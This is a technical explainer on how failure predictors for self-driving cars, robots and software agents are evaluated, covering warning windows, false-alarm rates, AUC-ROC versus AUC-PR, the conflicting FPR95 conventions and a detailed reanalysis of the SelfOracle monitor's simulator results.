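# Evaluating failure predictors for autonomous systems: false-alarm rates, fixed operating points and warning windows

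## How a failure predictor is scored

A failure predictor, or monitor, is a component that watches an autonomous system, such as a self-driving car, a robot or a software agent, while it runs and raises an alarm when a failure looks likely. For a car, a failure is a collision or a departure from the road; for a software agent, it is an unfinished task. Some papers call failures "misbehaviour". The alarm sets off a response, such as braking or a call to a human operator, but the monitor does not carry out the response itself.

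At each moment, most monitors compute a single number, the score, from sensor data or from data inside the system, such as a neural network's activations. A higher score means a more suspicious situation, and the monitor raises an alarm if the score is above a fixed threshold. In *Proactive Fault Management*, a set of lecture slides on computer systems, Salfner (2010) defines online failure prediction so that the output can be either a yes-or-no decision that a failure is imminent or a continuous measure of how failure-prone the situation is. An evaluation can grade either the scores or the alarms, and a monitor that does well on scores may still do poorly on alarms.

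The score a failure predictor produces is usually indirect evidence, because the ground truth is not available while the system runs. For cameras and object detectors, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) point out in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* that a car on the road has no record of which objects are really there, so a monitor has to look for signs such as disagreement between sensors or objects that vanish from one image to the next. An evaluator working later from a recording knows when the failures happened and can check the alarms against them.

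### Warning before the failure

Predicting a failure, unlike detecting one, means raising the alarm before it happens. An alarm that sounds at the moment of the crash is accurate but too late to be useful, and one that sounds slightly earlier may not help either. Cheng and colleagues describe a perception module that processes ten images per second and misses an object. The car drives on until the monitor detects the error. At 20 metres per second, it travels another 20 metres for every second of delay, and if detection takes too long, full braking no longer prevents the collision.

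Evaluators judge an alarm by whether it falls in a warning window, the stretch of time before a failure in which an alarm counts as correct. Many also leave a reaction period between the end of that window and the failure, so that the response has time to work. If the failure happens at time T, the reaction period lasts r seconds and the warning window lasts w seconds, then a correct alarm falls between T − r − w and T − r. For example, if a car crashes at second 100, with a reaction period of four seconds and a warning window of three, correct alarms fall between seconds 93 and 96. An alarm at second 98 is too late to count as correct. An alarm at second 90 counts as false even though the car crashes ten seconds later, because "false alarm" in this literature means an alarm outside the window.

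The reaction period and the warning window have different names in different papers. In *Propheticus* (2018) and other work on computer failures, a prediction made at time t refers to an interval that starts after a delay and lasts for a set period. *Propheticus* calls the delay (the reaction period) "lead-time" and the set period (the warning window) "prediction-period". From here on, "lead time" has its other common meaning, the measured time between the first alarm and the failure. *Two Birds with One Network* (2018), on industrial maintenance, uses the terms "filter window" and "evidence window", and describes the difficulty of choosing the length of the evidence window. Failures in a short window are easy to predict but leave little time for maintenance, while choosing a long one means assuming that the machine was already deteriorating when it may still have been healthy.

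Some protocols don't include a reaction period. *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2018) trains a monitor to warn if the driving model will fail at any point between now and a set horizon, so a warning given at the moment of failure still matches the training target. If one monitor is scored with a reaction period and another without, they may give a driver very different amounts of time to react even when their scores are the same.

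### Four counts and the ratios made from them

The evaluator cuts the recording into units, such as three-second windows. A unit is positive if an alarm there would be correct and negative if the system was safe. Each unit is then counted as a true positive, false positive, true negative or false negative.

| | Before a failure | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
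| No alarm | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

All the basic measures are ratios of these counts:

- True-positive rate (TPR), also called recall = TP / (TP + FN). This is the share of pre-failure units that get an alarm.
- False-positive rate (FPR) = FP / (FP + TN). This is the share of safe units that get an alarm.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP). This is the share of alarms that a failure follows, as the protocol defines it.
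- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).
- F-beta = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall), which equals (1 + β²)TP / ((1 + β²)TP + β²FN + FP).

The last form shows that β sets how much a missed failure weighs relative to a false alarm. The two weigh the same in F1, but in F3, β² is 9, so a miss weighs as much as nine false alarms. *Propheticus* chooses β by how serious each kind of error is for the system. It assigns F2 to systems where every missed failure is a problem but false alarms must still be limited, and F1 to systems whose operators accept some misses to keep false alarms low.

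An F-score that weights recall heavily can give a high score to a monitor that always raises an alarm. Such a monitor has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate, the share of positive units in the test data. If half the units are positive, it scores an F1 of 0.67 and an F3 of 0.91. A monitor with an F3 of 0.9 can therefore score worse than one that always raises an alarm, so readers need this baseline score on the same data to interpret an F-score.

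### Precision and the base rate

In an invented test of 10,000 three-second windows, 100 (1%) come before failures. A monitor with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 5% catches 80 of these and raises false alarms in 495 of the 9,900 safe windows. Of its 575 alarms, 80 are true, so precision is 14%. F1 is 0.24 and F3 is 0.54.

The general formula follows from the same steps. Write π for the base rate and N for the number of windows. Then TP = TPR × π × N and FP = FPR × (1 − π) × N. Put both into the definition of precision and N cancels:

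precision = (TPR × π) / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π))

*On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) gives this formula and notes that the base rate affects precision but not TPR or FPR, because each of those is calculated within a single class. The table shows the invented monitor's results when only the base rate changes.

| Base rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
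|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 250 | 94% | 0.86 |
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% | 0.71 |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% | 0.24 |
| 0.1% | 8 | about 500 | 1.6% | 0.03 |

When failures are rare, the false-positive rate limits precision far more than recall does. Perfect recall would raise precision in the 1% case only from 14% to 17%. Halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 24%, and the rate would have to fall to about 0.8% for half of all alarms to be true. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes this argument about software that looks for break-ins on computer networks, and concludes that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor.

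Test data often contain a much higher proportion of failures than real operation does. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) describes how researchers often keep every example of the rare class but discard most of the common one, which makes the measured precision too high. The paper suggests recomputing precision with the real base rate. This works if the safe situations in the test resemble those in use. If the test roads are foggier than the real ones, for example, the FPR will also change, and recomputing precision with the real base rate cannot correct for that.

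Even the example's 1% share of pre-failure windows is high. The 10,000 windows cover eight hours and twenty minutes, so if each failure has one pre-failure window, the car fails every five minutes on average. For a car that fails once in 100 hours, the same monitor would raise about 6,000 false alarms per failure.

### Areas under a curve

Each threshold gives one pair of TPR and FPR values, called the operating point. Lowering the threshold produces more alarms, both true and false. Plotting TPR against FPR for all thresholds gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve, called AUC-ROC or AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen pre-failure unit has a higher score than a randomly chosen safe unit, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and random scores give 0.5.

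AUC-PR is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is the average precision as recall runs from 0 to 1. Random scores give an AUC-PR equal to the base rate, so chance performance has no fixed value.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, derive how AUC-ROC and AUC-PR differ. AUC-ROC is one minus the average FPR when each positive unit's score is used in turn as the threshold. For AUC-PR, each FPR is first divided by the share of all units that would get an alarm at that threshold. The average is then multiplied by the share of negatives and subtracted from one. Few units get an alarm at a high threshold, so the division makes false alarms there count for more, whereas AUC-ROC treats all misordered pairs alike.

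Neither area is measured at a particular threshold, so two monitors with the same AUC-ROC can catch very different shares of pre-failure windows at the same FPR. Consider two invented monitors, again with 100 pre-failure and 9,900 safe windows. Monitor A scores 990 safe windows above every pre-failure window and all other safe windows below. Monitor B scores 80 of the pre-failure windows above every safe window and scatters the other 20 among the safe ones at random. Both have an AUC-ROC of 0.9. At a threshold that gives an FPR of 5%, monitor A catches none of the pre-failure windows and monitor B catches 81%.

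AUC-PR does distinguish the two monitors, at about 0.05 for A and 0.81 for B. But it depends on the base rate in the test data. With equal numbers of pre-failure and safe windows, the same monitor A would have an AUC-PR of 0.76. AUC-ROC doesn't depend on the base rate, so it is more comparable across datasets, but a value of 0.9 doesn't show how many alarms will be true. AUC-PR can also fail to reveal the threshold problem. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) reports that in tests of SelfOracle, a monitor for simulated cars, the variant with the highest overall AUC-PR caught under 10% of pre-failure windows at its own threshold.

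Neither area accounts for timing, so an alarm at the start of the warning window earns the same credit as one at the end. Researchers who care about earliness report lead time separately, but they need to report precision with it, because a predictor that warns constantly will always warn early. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) tested several predictors of graphics processor failures in computing clusters. One of them, ChatTime, caught every case of one fault type, but with 121 false-positive cases and a precision of 0.047, which implies about six real cases.

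AUC-ROC also depends on which pairs of runs are compared. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) examined predictors for software agents that attempt the same tasks several times. A scorer that used only the difficulty of each task, and no information from the current run, reached a pooled AUC-ROC of 0.9454. Among runs of the same task it scored 0.5000, which is chance level, so its pooled score came almost entirely from comparing hard tasks with easy ones.

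### Why a running monitor has one operating point

A monitor in service uses one threshold at a time, and the brake engages when the monitor's score exceeds it. The other points on the curve show how the monitor would perform at other thresholds the operator could have chosen. If the system responds in stages, such as a warning followed by a stop, each stage has its own threshold and operating point.

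Salfner notes that frequent wrong predictions can also make a computer system less available than it would be without prediction, because needless restarts and repairs take it out of service. Whether a monitor is worth having therefore depends on the rates at the threshold in use.

To find those rates, an evaluator sets the threshold on separate data and keeps it fixed during the test. The evaluator can fix the FPR at a level the operator can tolerate and report the recall, or fix the recall and report the FPR, as *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) does at a recall of 95%. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports precision at recalls of 30%, 50% and 70%. Some predictors assign exactly the same score to many situations, so the paper averages over random orderings of the tied situations. A threshold in a real car cannot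 separate tied situations, so the car would have to raise an alarm for all of them or none.

A change that lowers AUC-ROC can improve performance at the chosen operating point. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tested monitors that read the internal activations of language-model agents. In one exploratory experiment, the researchers trained a monitor to do well only at false-positive rates (FPRs) up to 10%. AUC-ROC fell from 0.9344 to 0.9184, but at a threshold aimed at 10% FPR, recall rose from 0.778 to 0.811 and the observed FPR fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. The experiment shows little more than that such an improvement is possible, because the researchers had already looked at the test results and a similar attempt with a 5% target cut recall from 0.72 to 0.57.

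AUC-ROC is still useful for comparing two ways of computing a score when the researcher doesn't know who will use them or how harmful a false alarm will be. McDermott and colleagues recommend it in this situation because it doesn't favor any one part of the score range. They also recommend it over AUC-PR when misses are especially harmful, because thresholds will then be low and AUC-PR gives more weight to high scores. This contradicts the widespread advice to use AUC-PR when positives are rare. They found that advice in 424 publications, 167 of which cited no source for it. AUC-ROC also makes fuller use of scarce data. In the invented test above, it uses 990,000 pairs, while an FPR of 0.1% is based on about ten safe windows.

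Averaging over every threshold is harder to justify, though, once the intended use is known. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) proposes a compromise: averaging over only the thresholds that a service with limited capacity would use. This requires estimates of that capacity and of how people respond to alarms, which a researcher with a benchmark seldom has.

### Frames, windows and episodes

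Some papers calculate the FPR over frames, others over windows or episodes. A frame is a single image or time step. A window is a run of consecutive frames, typically lasting a few seconds. An episode is a whole drive, a whole task attempt or, in maintenance, the time from one failure to the next.

The unit determines how many false alarms an operator will face:

false alarms per hour = safe units per hour × FPR

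An hour contains 1,200 three-second windows. If nearly all of them are safe, a false-positive rate (FPR) of 5% produces about 60 false alarms per hour, or one a minute. At ten frames per second, an hour contains 36,000 frames, and the same FPR produces false alarms on about 1,800 of them. To stay at one false alarm per hour, a monitor needs an FPR of about 0.08% per window or 0.003% per frame.

Rashidi (2026), in *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, made this conversion for software that looks for unusual events in surveillance video. Tested on the same scenes that supplied its training images, the software had an average AUC-ROC of 0.704. At the threshold that catches 90% of unusual frames, it produced a median of 26,406 false alarms per hour at ten frames per second, or an FPR of about 73%. This count treats each alarmed frame as a separate alarm, but a guard would see long unbroken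 alarms rather than seven separate ones every second.

False alarms cluster, so the rule for merging them affects the result. Falcon, the graphics-processor study's own predictor, raised an alert only after several high scores within a short span, then suppressed repeats during a cooldown. Removing the cooldown worsened results for all four fault types. Removing the requirement for several high scores raised recall for one fault from 0.423 to 0.692 but lowered F1 from 0.500 to 0.409, which implies that precision fell from about 0.61 to 0.29. When a predictor uses such rules, its operating point depends on them as well as on the threshold.

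The share of safe episodes with a false alarm depends on how the alarms are distributed as well as on the false-positive rate (FPR) per window. Suppose a safe five-minute drive contains 100 windows and the FPR per window is 5%. If false alarms occurred independently, 99.4% of safe drives would contain at least one. If they were concentrated in as few drives as possible, the share would be only 5%. An evaluator therefore has to count the safe drives that contain a false alarm directly.

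Some protocols count true positives by failure but false positives by alarm. *Analysis of key flavors of event-driven predictive maintenance* (2021) counts at most one true positive per failure, however many correct alarms precede it, but counts every alarm that comes too early as a separate false positive. It ignores alarms during repair. When a monitor repeats its alarms, its precision under these rules can be much lower than the share of its alarms that were correct, because the repeated correct alarms add no true positives.

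## False-positive rate at 95% true-positive rate

The false-positive rate at 95% true-positive rate, or FPR95, compares monitors at a single operating point. The evaluator lowers the threshold until the monitor catches 95% of the positive units, and then measures the share of negative units that also score above it. Lower values are better. A monitor with random scores has an FPR95 of about 95%, because it has to flag about 95% of all units to catch 95% of the positives.

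The measure became standard in out-of-distribution detection, recognising inputs unlike the data a neural network was trained on. A network trained to tell automobiles from trucks will still give one of its labels to a picture of a house number, so researchers build detectors to flag such images. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) used FPR95 to evaluate the detector ODIN in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) lists FPR95 among the field's established metrics, and *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) describes it together with AUC-ROC as the conventional evaluation.

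The calculation has three steps:

1. Sort the positive units by score, from highest to lowest.
2. Go down the list until it includes 95% of them. The last score included is the threshold.
3. Count the negative units that score at or above the threshold, and divide by the number of all negative units.

The earlier invented test has 100 pre-failure windows, which are the positives, and 9,900 safe ones. The threshold for a 95% true-positive rate is the 95th-highest score among the pre-failure windows. If 2,970 safe windows score at or above it, FPR95 is 30% and precision is about 3%.

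### Two opposite readings

The three steps don't specify which class is positive, and researchers disagree about it. Liang and colleagues call normal images positive. Their detector, ODIN, scores an image by the classifier's highest class probability, after two adjustments that make normal images stand out more, so a high score means that the image looks normal. The threshold is the score that 95% of normal images reach, and a false positive is a foreign image that also reaches it. FPR95 is therefore the share of foreign images that the detector misses when 5% of normal images set off an alarm. On a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, ODIN cut FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% when the foreign images came from another collection, Tiny ImageNet.

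*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) treats abnormal inputs as positive, so FPR95 is the share of normal images that set off a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of the abnormal ones. The method shows the network a large and varied set of unusual images during training so that it learns to recognise others. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, this reduced the average FPR95 from 34.9% to 9.5%.

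Both papers improve on the same baseline, the classifier's unadjusted highest probability. Their baseline figures, 34.7% and 34.9%, are close but measure different quantities. The 34.7% is the share of abnormal images missed, while the 34.9% is the share of normal images that set off an alarm. The networks and test images also differed.

| Positive class | Rate held at 5% | Rate reported as FPR95 |
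|---|---|---|
| Normal inputs | normal inputs that get an alarm | abnormal inputs missed |
| Abnormal inputs | abnormal inputs missed | normal inputs that get an alarm |

Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) point out this mismatch in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*. They warn that a large benchmark and a well-known method paper use the name FPR95 for different metrics, and that some authors never state which class is positive. When they ran ODIN with its published network weights, they again found 4.3% on Tiny ImageNet, but they list it as a false-negative rate rather than a false-positive rate because they call abnormal images positive.

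The difference matters most when a detector does badly. With photographs of house numbers as the foreign images, ODIN missed 50.9% of them at a threshold where 5% of normal images set off an alarm. Under the convention of Liang and colleagues, this result is an FPR95 of 50.9%. Someone who took that for a false-alarm rate would wrongly conclude that the detector catches 95% of the house numbers and raises an alarm on half of the normal images.

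Both conventions are still in use. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) defines normal inputs as positive, as Liang and colleagues did. Work on robots tends to treat failures as positive. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a positive is a run in which the robot fails, and the false-positive rate is the share of successful runs that trigger a warning. From here on, FPR95 means the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of failures.

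A low FPR95 for detecting abnormal images is also weak evidence that a monitor will predict failures, because an abnormal input is not the same as a failure. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) tried to predict when an object detector would miss a person in a photograph. On ordinary photographs, three methods borrowed from out-of-distribution detection had AUC-ROC values between 0.525 and 0.543, barely above chance, while a monitor trained on labelled misses reached 0.929.

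### Fixing the recall or fixing the false alarms

To find the score that 95% of failures reach, an evaluator needs scores from recorded failures. Fixing the false-positive rate instead requires only data from safe operation, because the evaluator can set the threshold so that 5%, or 1%, of the safe scores lie above it. The evaluator then needs failures only to measure recall. For a new robot or car, safe operation data is easy to collect and failures are scarce, so a developer can often set a threshold by false-positive rate long before there are enough failures to set one by recall.

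When normal inputs are the positive class, fixing the true-positive rate at 95% means that 5% of normal inputs raise false alarms. ODIN's threshold therefore depends only on normal images. But Liang and colleagues tuned its other settings on 1,000 images from each collection of abnormal images. Hendrycks and colleagues avoided this kind of tuning because in real use the abnormal inputs are unknown in advance.

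Several recent monitors use the false-alarm rate to set their thresholds. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) sets its threshold at a 5% false-alarm rate on successful episodes, and its monitor raises an alarm only after three consecutive frames above that threshold. SelfOracle, a monitor for simulated cars, also sets its threshold from normal driving. Zimmermann and colleagues tuned their threshold to a false-positive rate of 5% on a validation set of ordinary photographs, then applied it unchanged to six collections of unusual images, such as sketches, cartoons and scenes in bad weather.

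Their results show the weakness of setting a false-alarm budget on normal data. In ordinary photographs, the object detector found 64.3% of the people with no monitor and 84.5% in the photographs that the monitor accepted. In the bad-weather collection the figure rose only from 66.1% to 71.4%, and the average over all six unusual collections rose from 29.1% to 34.2%. The threshold was the same throughout, but one that gives 5% false alarms on ordinary photographs may not give 5% on sketches, and it guarantees nothing about the share of failures caught. A threshold fitted to past failures has a similar weakness, because future failures may look different.

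Some evaluators fix neither rate. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, report AUC-ROC and average precision. For two of their monitors, they chose the threshold that maximises Youden's J, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, on labelled training frames. This rule needs labelled examples of both failures and safe frames, and it does not control the number of alarms. Two monitors for the same map-drawing network raised alarms on 29.1% and 15.9% of frames.

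In *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew report FPR95 for eight detectors tested on a simulated lunar lander. They introduced a fault, such as an engine control that sticks, at step 166 of a run of up to 500 steps. Every later step counted as positive, whether or not the lander crashed, and the negatives were the same steps from a matching run without the fault. PEDM, which compares the lander's movement with a learned model's predictions, had the lowest average FPR95, at 37.8% over nine kinds of fault.

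PEDM raises its alarms at a different threshold from the one used to calculate that figure. Mittag and colleagues set the FPR95 threshold separately for each run, using scores recorded after the fault, and averaged the results. A monitor in service can't do this. PEDM's own alarm threshold was the highest score it had produced in held-out normal operation. For a fault that exaggerates the lander's movements, its FPR95 was a respectable 17.0%, but at its own threshold the first alarm came on average 297 steps after the fault began, out of a possible 334. In this case FPR95 measures how well the scores separate faulty from normal operation, and it doesn't show when the running monitor would sound its alarm.

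### Two monitors with the same AUC-ROC

In the lander tests, the best detector for the exaggerated-movement fault had an AUC-ROC of 0.927 and an FPR95 of 17%. The best detector for the stuck control had a similar AUC-ROC, 0.919, but an FPR95 of 51%. A new hypothetical pair of monitors, with normally distributed scores, shows how such a gap arises and how fixing the false-positive rate instead of the true-positive rate can reverse a ranking.

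The two monitors, again called A and B, give safe windows scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Pre-failure scores have a mean of 1.81 and a standard deviation of 1 for monitor A, and a mean of 2.87 and a standard deviation of 2 for monitor B. For normal distributions, AUC-ROC is Φ(d / √(s² + 1)), where d is the mean pre-failure score, s is its standard deviation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Both monitors have an AUC-ROC of 0.90.

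At a false-positive rate of 1%, both monitors have a threshold of 2.33, because their safe scores have the same distribution. Monitor A's mean pre-failure score is half a standard deviation below that threshold, so it catches 30% of pre-failure windows. The mean for Monitor B is above the threshold, and Monitor B catches 61%.

A recall of 95% requires a threshold 1.645 standard deviations below the mean pre-failure score, which is 1.81 − 1.645 = 0.165 for A and 2.87 − 2 × 1.645 = −0.42 for B. 43% of safe windows score above A's threshold and 66% score above B's, so A now looks better.

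| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC-ROC | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Pre-failure windows caught at 1% false alarms | 30% | 61% |
| False alarms when 95% of pre-failure windows are caught | 43% | 66% |
| Pre-failure windows missed at 5% false alarms | 43% | 27% |

The last two rows show the two versions of FPR95. When failures are the positive class, A has the lower false-positive rate, at 43% compared with 66% for B. B has the lower rate when safe windows are the positive class, at 27% compared with 43% for A. Two papers could therefore test the same two monitors on the same data, both report "FPR95", and recommend different monitors.

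Monitor B's scores are widely spread because it detects some failures easily and barely detects others. It does well under a strict limit on false alarms because it can still catch the easy failures. Reaching 95% recall requires a threshold low enough to catch the hard ones, whose scores overlap with those of ordinary safe driving. Which monitor is better depends on what an alarm triggers. With three-second windows, a 1% false-positive rate means about 12 false alarms an hour. At 95% recall, A would raise about 520 an hour and B about 800. No driver would tolerate either of these higher rates, so if the alarm applies the brakes, the comparison at 1% is the relevant one and B is better. If an alarm only starts a second, slower check that has little downside, high recall may matter more, and A is better at high recall.

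### Why 95%, and how many failures it takes

The true-positive rate doesn't have to be fixed at 95%. Hendrycks and colleagues argue for a strict, fixed threshold because it is useful to catch nearly all anomalies with few false alarms, and because such a threshold clearly separates strong detectors. They used 95% for images and 90% for text, and Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found papers that use 80%. In the simulated dangerous scenarios of *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, 50.4% of samples were positive and precision at 50% recall was 95.0% with one of the driving systems, which implies a false-positive rate of about 2.7%. That rate isn't comparable with an FPR95, because at 50% recall half of the collisions get no warning.

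The choice of recall level can change which monitor ranks higher. The curves of monitors A and B cross at a recall of about 86% and a false-positive rate of about 23%. At 80% recall, B has the lower false-positive rate (12% against A's 17%), but at 90% recall, A does (30% against B's 38%). A shared convention of 95% recall makes papers comparable, which helps when a field ranks dozens of methods. But it doesn't establish whether missing one failure in twenty is acceptable, and for collisions it may well not be.

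The convention also suited a field with many positives. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so when normal images are the positives, the detector misses 500 of them and the threshold is stable. Test data for a robot or a car contains far fewer failures. With 20 failures, the monitor may miss only one, so the threshold is the second-lowest failure score. With fewer than 20, it may miss none, so the result is the false-positive rate at a 100% true-positive rate.

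When a test includes few failures, one unusual failure can change the measured FPR95 a lot. If an evaluator tested monitor A, whose true FPR95 is 43%, on 20 independent failures and a very large number of safe windows, the measured value would fall between 15% and 61% in nine out of ten tests. For monitor B, the range would be 10% to 91%. With 500 failures, A's range would narrow to between 37% and 49%. With few failures, the threshold also tends to be too high to catch 95% of new failures. A threshold set at the second-lowest of 20 failure scores catches only about 90% of them on average, whatever the distribution of the scores.

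Setting the threshold with a false-alarm budget largely avoids this problem. If the evaluator sets a 1% budget on 9,900 independent safe windows, 99 of them lie above the threshold, and the true false-positive rate will usually be between 0.8% and 1.2%. Neighbouring windows from one drive resemble each other, so the real spread is wider, but more safe driving data will reduce it. Recall at that threshold still depends on the failures available. With 20 failures, each one changes recall by five percentage points.

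## SelfOracle: predicting when a simulated car will leave the road

SelfOracle is a failure predictor for self-driving cars that steer by camera. Andrea Stocco, Michael Weiss, Marco Calzana and Paolo Tonella, of the Università della Svizzera italiana in Lugano, described it in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, a 2019 preprint that they revised for a software engineering conference in 2020. Both versions list the correct, false and missed alarms for every variant of the monitor at two thresholds, so readers can recompute the rates and check the claims. Later studies, including *ThirdEye* (2022) and *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, used SelfOracle or other autoencoder-based monitors as baselines.

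The cars in the study learned to drive by imitation. A neural network was trained on camera images paired with the steering angles that a human driver had chosen, and it learned to produce an angle for any image, however unfamiliar. The researchers defined a failure at the level of the whole car, as a collision or a departure from the road. They didn't judge single steering angles because nobody knows the best angle for a new situation and a crash usually follows from a chain of small errors.

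SelfOracle receives the same camera images as the driving network but no data from inside the network, so developers can add it to any car that steers by camera. But it gives an image the same score whichever network is driving, even if one network drives well in rain and another doesn't.

### Reconstruction error as the score

The score comes from an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from that code. An autoencoder trained only on normal driving rebuilds familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly. The reconstruction error e is the average squared difference between the original and the rebuilt image:

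e = (1 / WHC) × Σ (original value − rebuilt value)²

Here W and H are the width and height in pixels, C is the number of colour channels, and the sum runs over every pixel and channel. The August 2019 technical report on SelfOracle illustrates a drive in which the error was 0.0137 in sunshine and 0.0588 in heavy rain at night, when the car left the road. The threshold was 0.025.

One odd frame can have a high error without affecting the driving, so SelfOracle averages the error over the last k frames and compares the average with the threshold. The results hardly changed for k between 4 and 15.

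The researchers tried four single-image autoencoders: a simple one with one hidden layer, a deep one with five layers, a convolutional one, and a variational autoencoder (VAE), which learns a probability distribution over the codes. A fifth variant, an LSTM, predicts each frame from the frames before it, so its error measures how much the new frame differs from the prediction.

### A threshold from normal driving

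SelfOracle's threshold comes from a false-alarm budget, ε. The researchers computed the reconstruction errors of the training images, all from normal driving, and fitted a Gamma distribution to them. This is a skewed distribution over positive numbers with the density

f(x) = β^α × x^(α−1) × e^(−βx) / Γ(α)

where α sets the shape, β sets the scale and Γ is the Gamma function. The e in this formula is the mathematical constant, not the reconstruction error. The fitting procedure picks the α and β that make the observed errors most likely. If F is the cumulative distribution, so that F(x) is the share of normal errors up to x, the threshold is

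θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε)

In the paper's example, which uses the VAE with a driving network called DAVE-2, the fit gave α = 15 and β = 392. The mean normal error is 15 / 392, or about 0.038. The threshold is about 0.056 for a false-alarm rate of 5% and about 0.065 for a rate of 1%. The stricter threshold is only about one-sixth higher, but it reduced the share of pre-failure windows caught with DAVE-2 from 76% to 55%.

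The researchers fitted a Gamma curve because very high errors are rare in normal driving. Above the highest recorded error, a raw count gives a false-alarm rate of zero, while the curve still gives a small positive value. This is useful when the allowed false-alarm rate is very low, such as one in 10,000. It matters much less at 5% and 1%, since about 1,250 of the 124,638 training images lie above the 99th percentile. The researchers report results only at 5% and 1% because the monitor caught almost no failures at stricter rates.

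Theory only roughly justifies the Gamma distribution. The researchers assume that the error at each pixel is normally distributed, so the total is a sum of squared normal errors. This sum follows a Gamma distribution exactly if the errors are independent and have equal variances, but neighbouring pixels are not independent and the researchers allow the variances to differ. A shape of 15 corresponds to 30 independent errors, whereas an image has thousands of pixels. The practical test is whether the fitted threshold gives the intended false-alarm rate on new drives.

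### Seventy-two drives in a simulator

The researchers used the Udacity simulator, a program for training and testing self-driving software, with three tracks called Lake, Jungle and Mountain. They trained three driving networks, DAVE-2, Epoch and Chauffeur, until each could drive several laps in sunshine without failing. Each network then drove two laps of each track under each of eight conditions, for a total of 72 two-lap drives. The conditions were sunshine, a day-night cycle, rain, snow, fog, and the day-night cycle combined with each of rain, snow and fog.

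During a drive, the intensity of the weather rose and fell over 60 seconds, from 100 to 10,000 raindrops per second for rain, so that the car drove every part of the track in both mild and severe weather. The car's top speed was 30 miles per hour. When it crashed or left the road, the simulator put it back on the track at the next waypoint, so one drive could include many failures.

The researchers used the nine sunny drives to measure false alarms in conditions familiar to the monitor. The other 63 drives took place in unfamiliar conditions and include both failures and safe driving. The researchers recorded 765 failures. If nearly all happened in those 63 drives, which contain 656,160 images, the cars failed about once every 860 images, or a little more than once every minute and a half.

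### Which windows count

The researchers cut each recording into windows and labelled each one by its distance from the next failure. The timeline below is for a failure at frame 141.

| | Normal window | Normal window | Warning window | Reaction period | Failure | Healing period | Normal window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frames | 1–30 | 31–60 | 61–90 | 91–140 | 141 | 142–201 | 202–231 |
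| Alarm counts as | false | false | correct | not counted | not counted | not counted | false |

The simulator recorded 10 to 13 frames per second, so a correct alarm comes about four to eight seconds before the failure. A car at top speed travels 50 to 70 metres during the reaction period. The healing period gives the car time to settle back on the road before scoring resumes.

Some of the alarms counted as false in the results may be early warnings of real failures, such as an alarm at frame 50 triggered by the same rain that makes the car leave the road at frame 141.

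The labelling also leaves out failures that closely follow another. A healing period, a warning window and a reaction period together take up 140 frames, or 11 to 14 seconds. If the car fails again sooner than that, the second failure has no warning window. This probably explains why the results include only 526 pre-failure windows for 765 failures.

### What an AUC-ROC of 0.92 hides

The table gives the totals over all three driving networks for the VAE and for DeepRoad, the monitor the researchers used for comparison. All rows except the last cover the drives with unusual conditions.

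| | VAE, 5% budget | VAE, 1% budget | DeepRoad, 5% budget | DeepRoad, 1% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 405 | 294 | 172 | 110 |
| False positives | 1,027 | 619 | 1,246 | 909 |
| True negatives | 7,622 | 11,208 | 11,651 | 13,442 |
| Missed pre-failure windows | 121 | 232 | 354 | 416 |
| True-positive rate (recall) | 77.0% | 55.9% | 32.7% | 20.9% |
| False-positive rate per window | 11.9% | 5.2% | 9.7% | 6.3% |
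| Precision | 28.3% | 32.2% | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| F1 | 0.414 | 0.409 | 0.177 | 0.142 |
| False-positive rate in sunshine | 4.6% | 0.2% | 5.4% | 4.0% |

At the 5% budget, 1,027 of the VAE's 1,432 alarms were false (72%). Its AUC-PR of 0.320 reflects this problem better than its AUC-ROC of 0.924, which suggests an accurate monitor.

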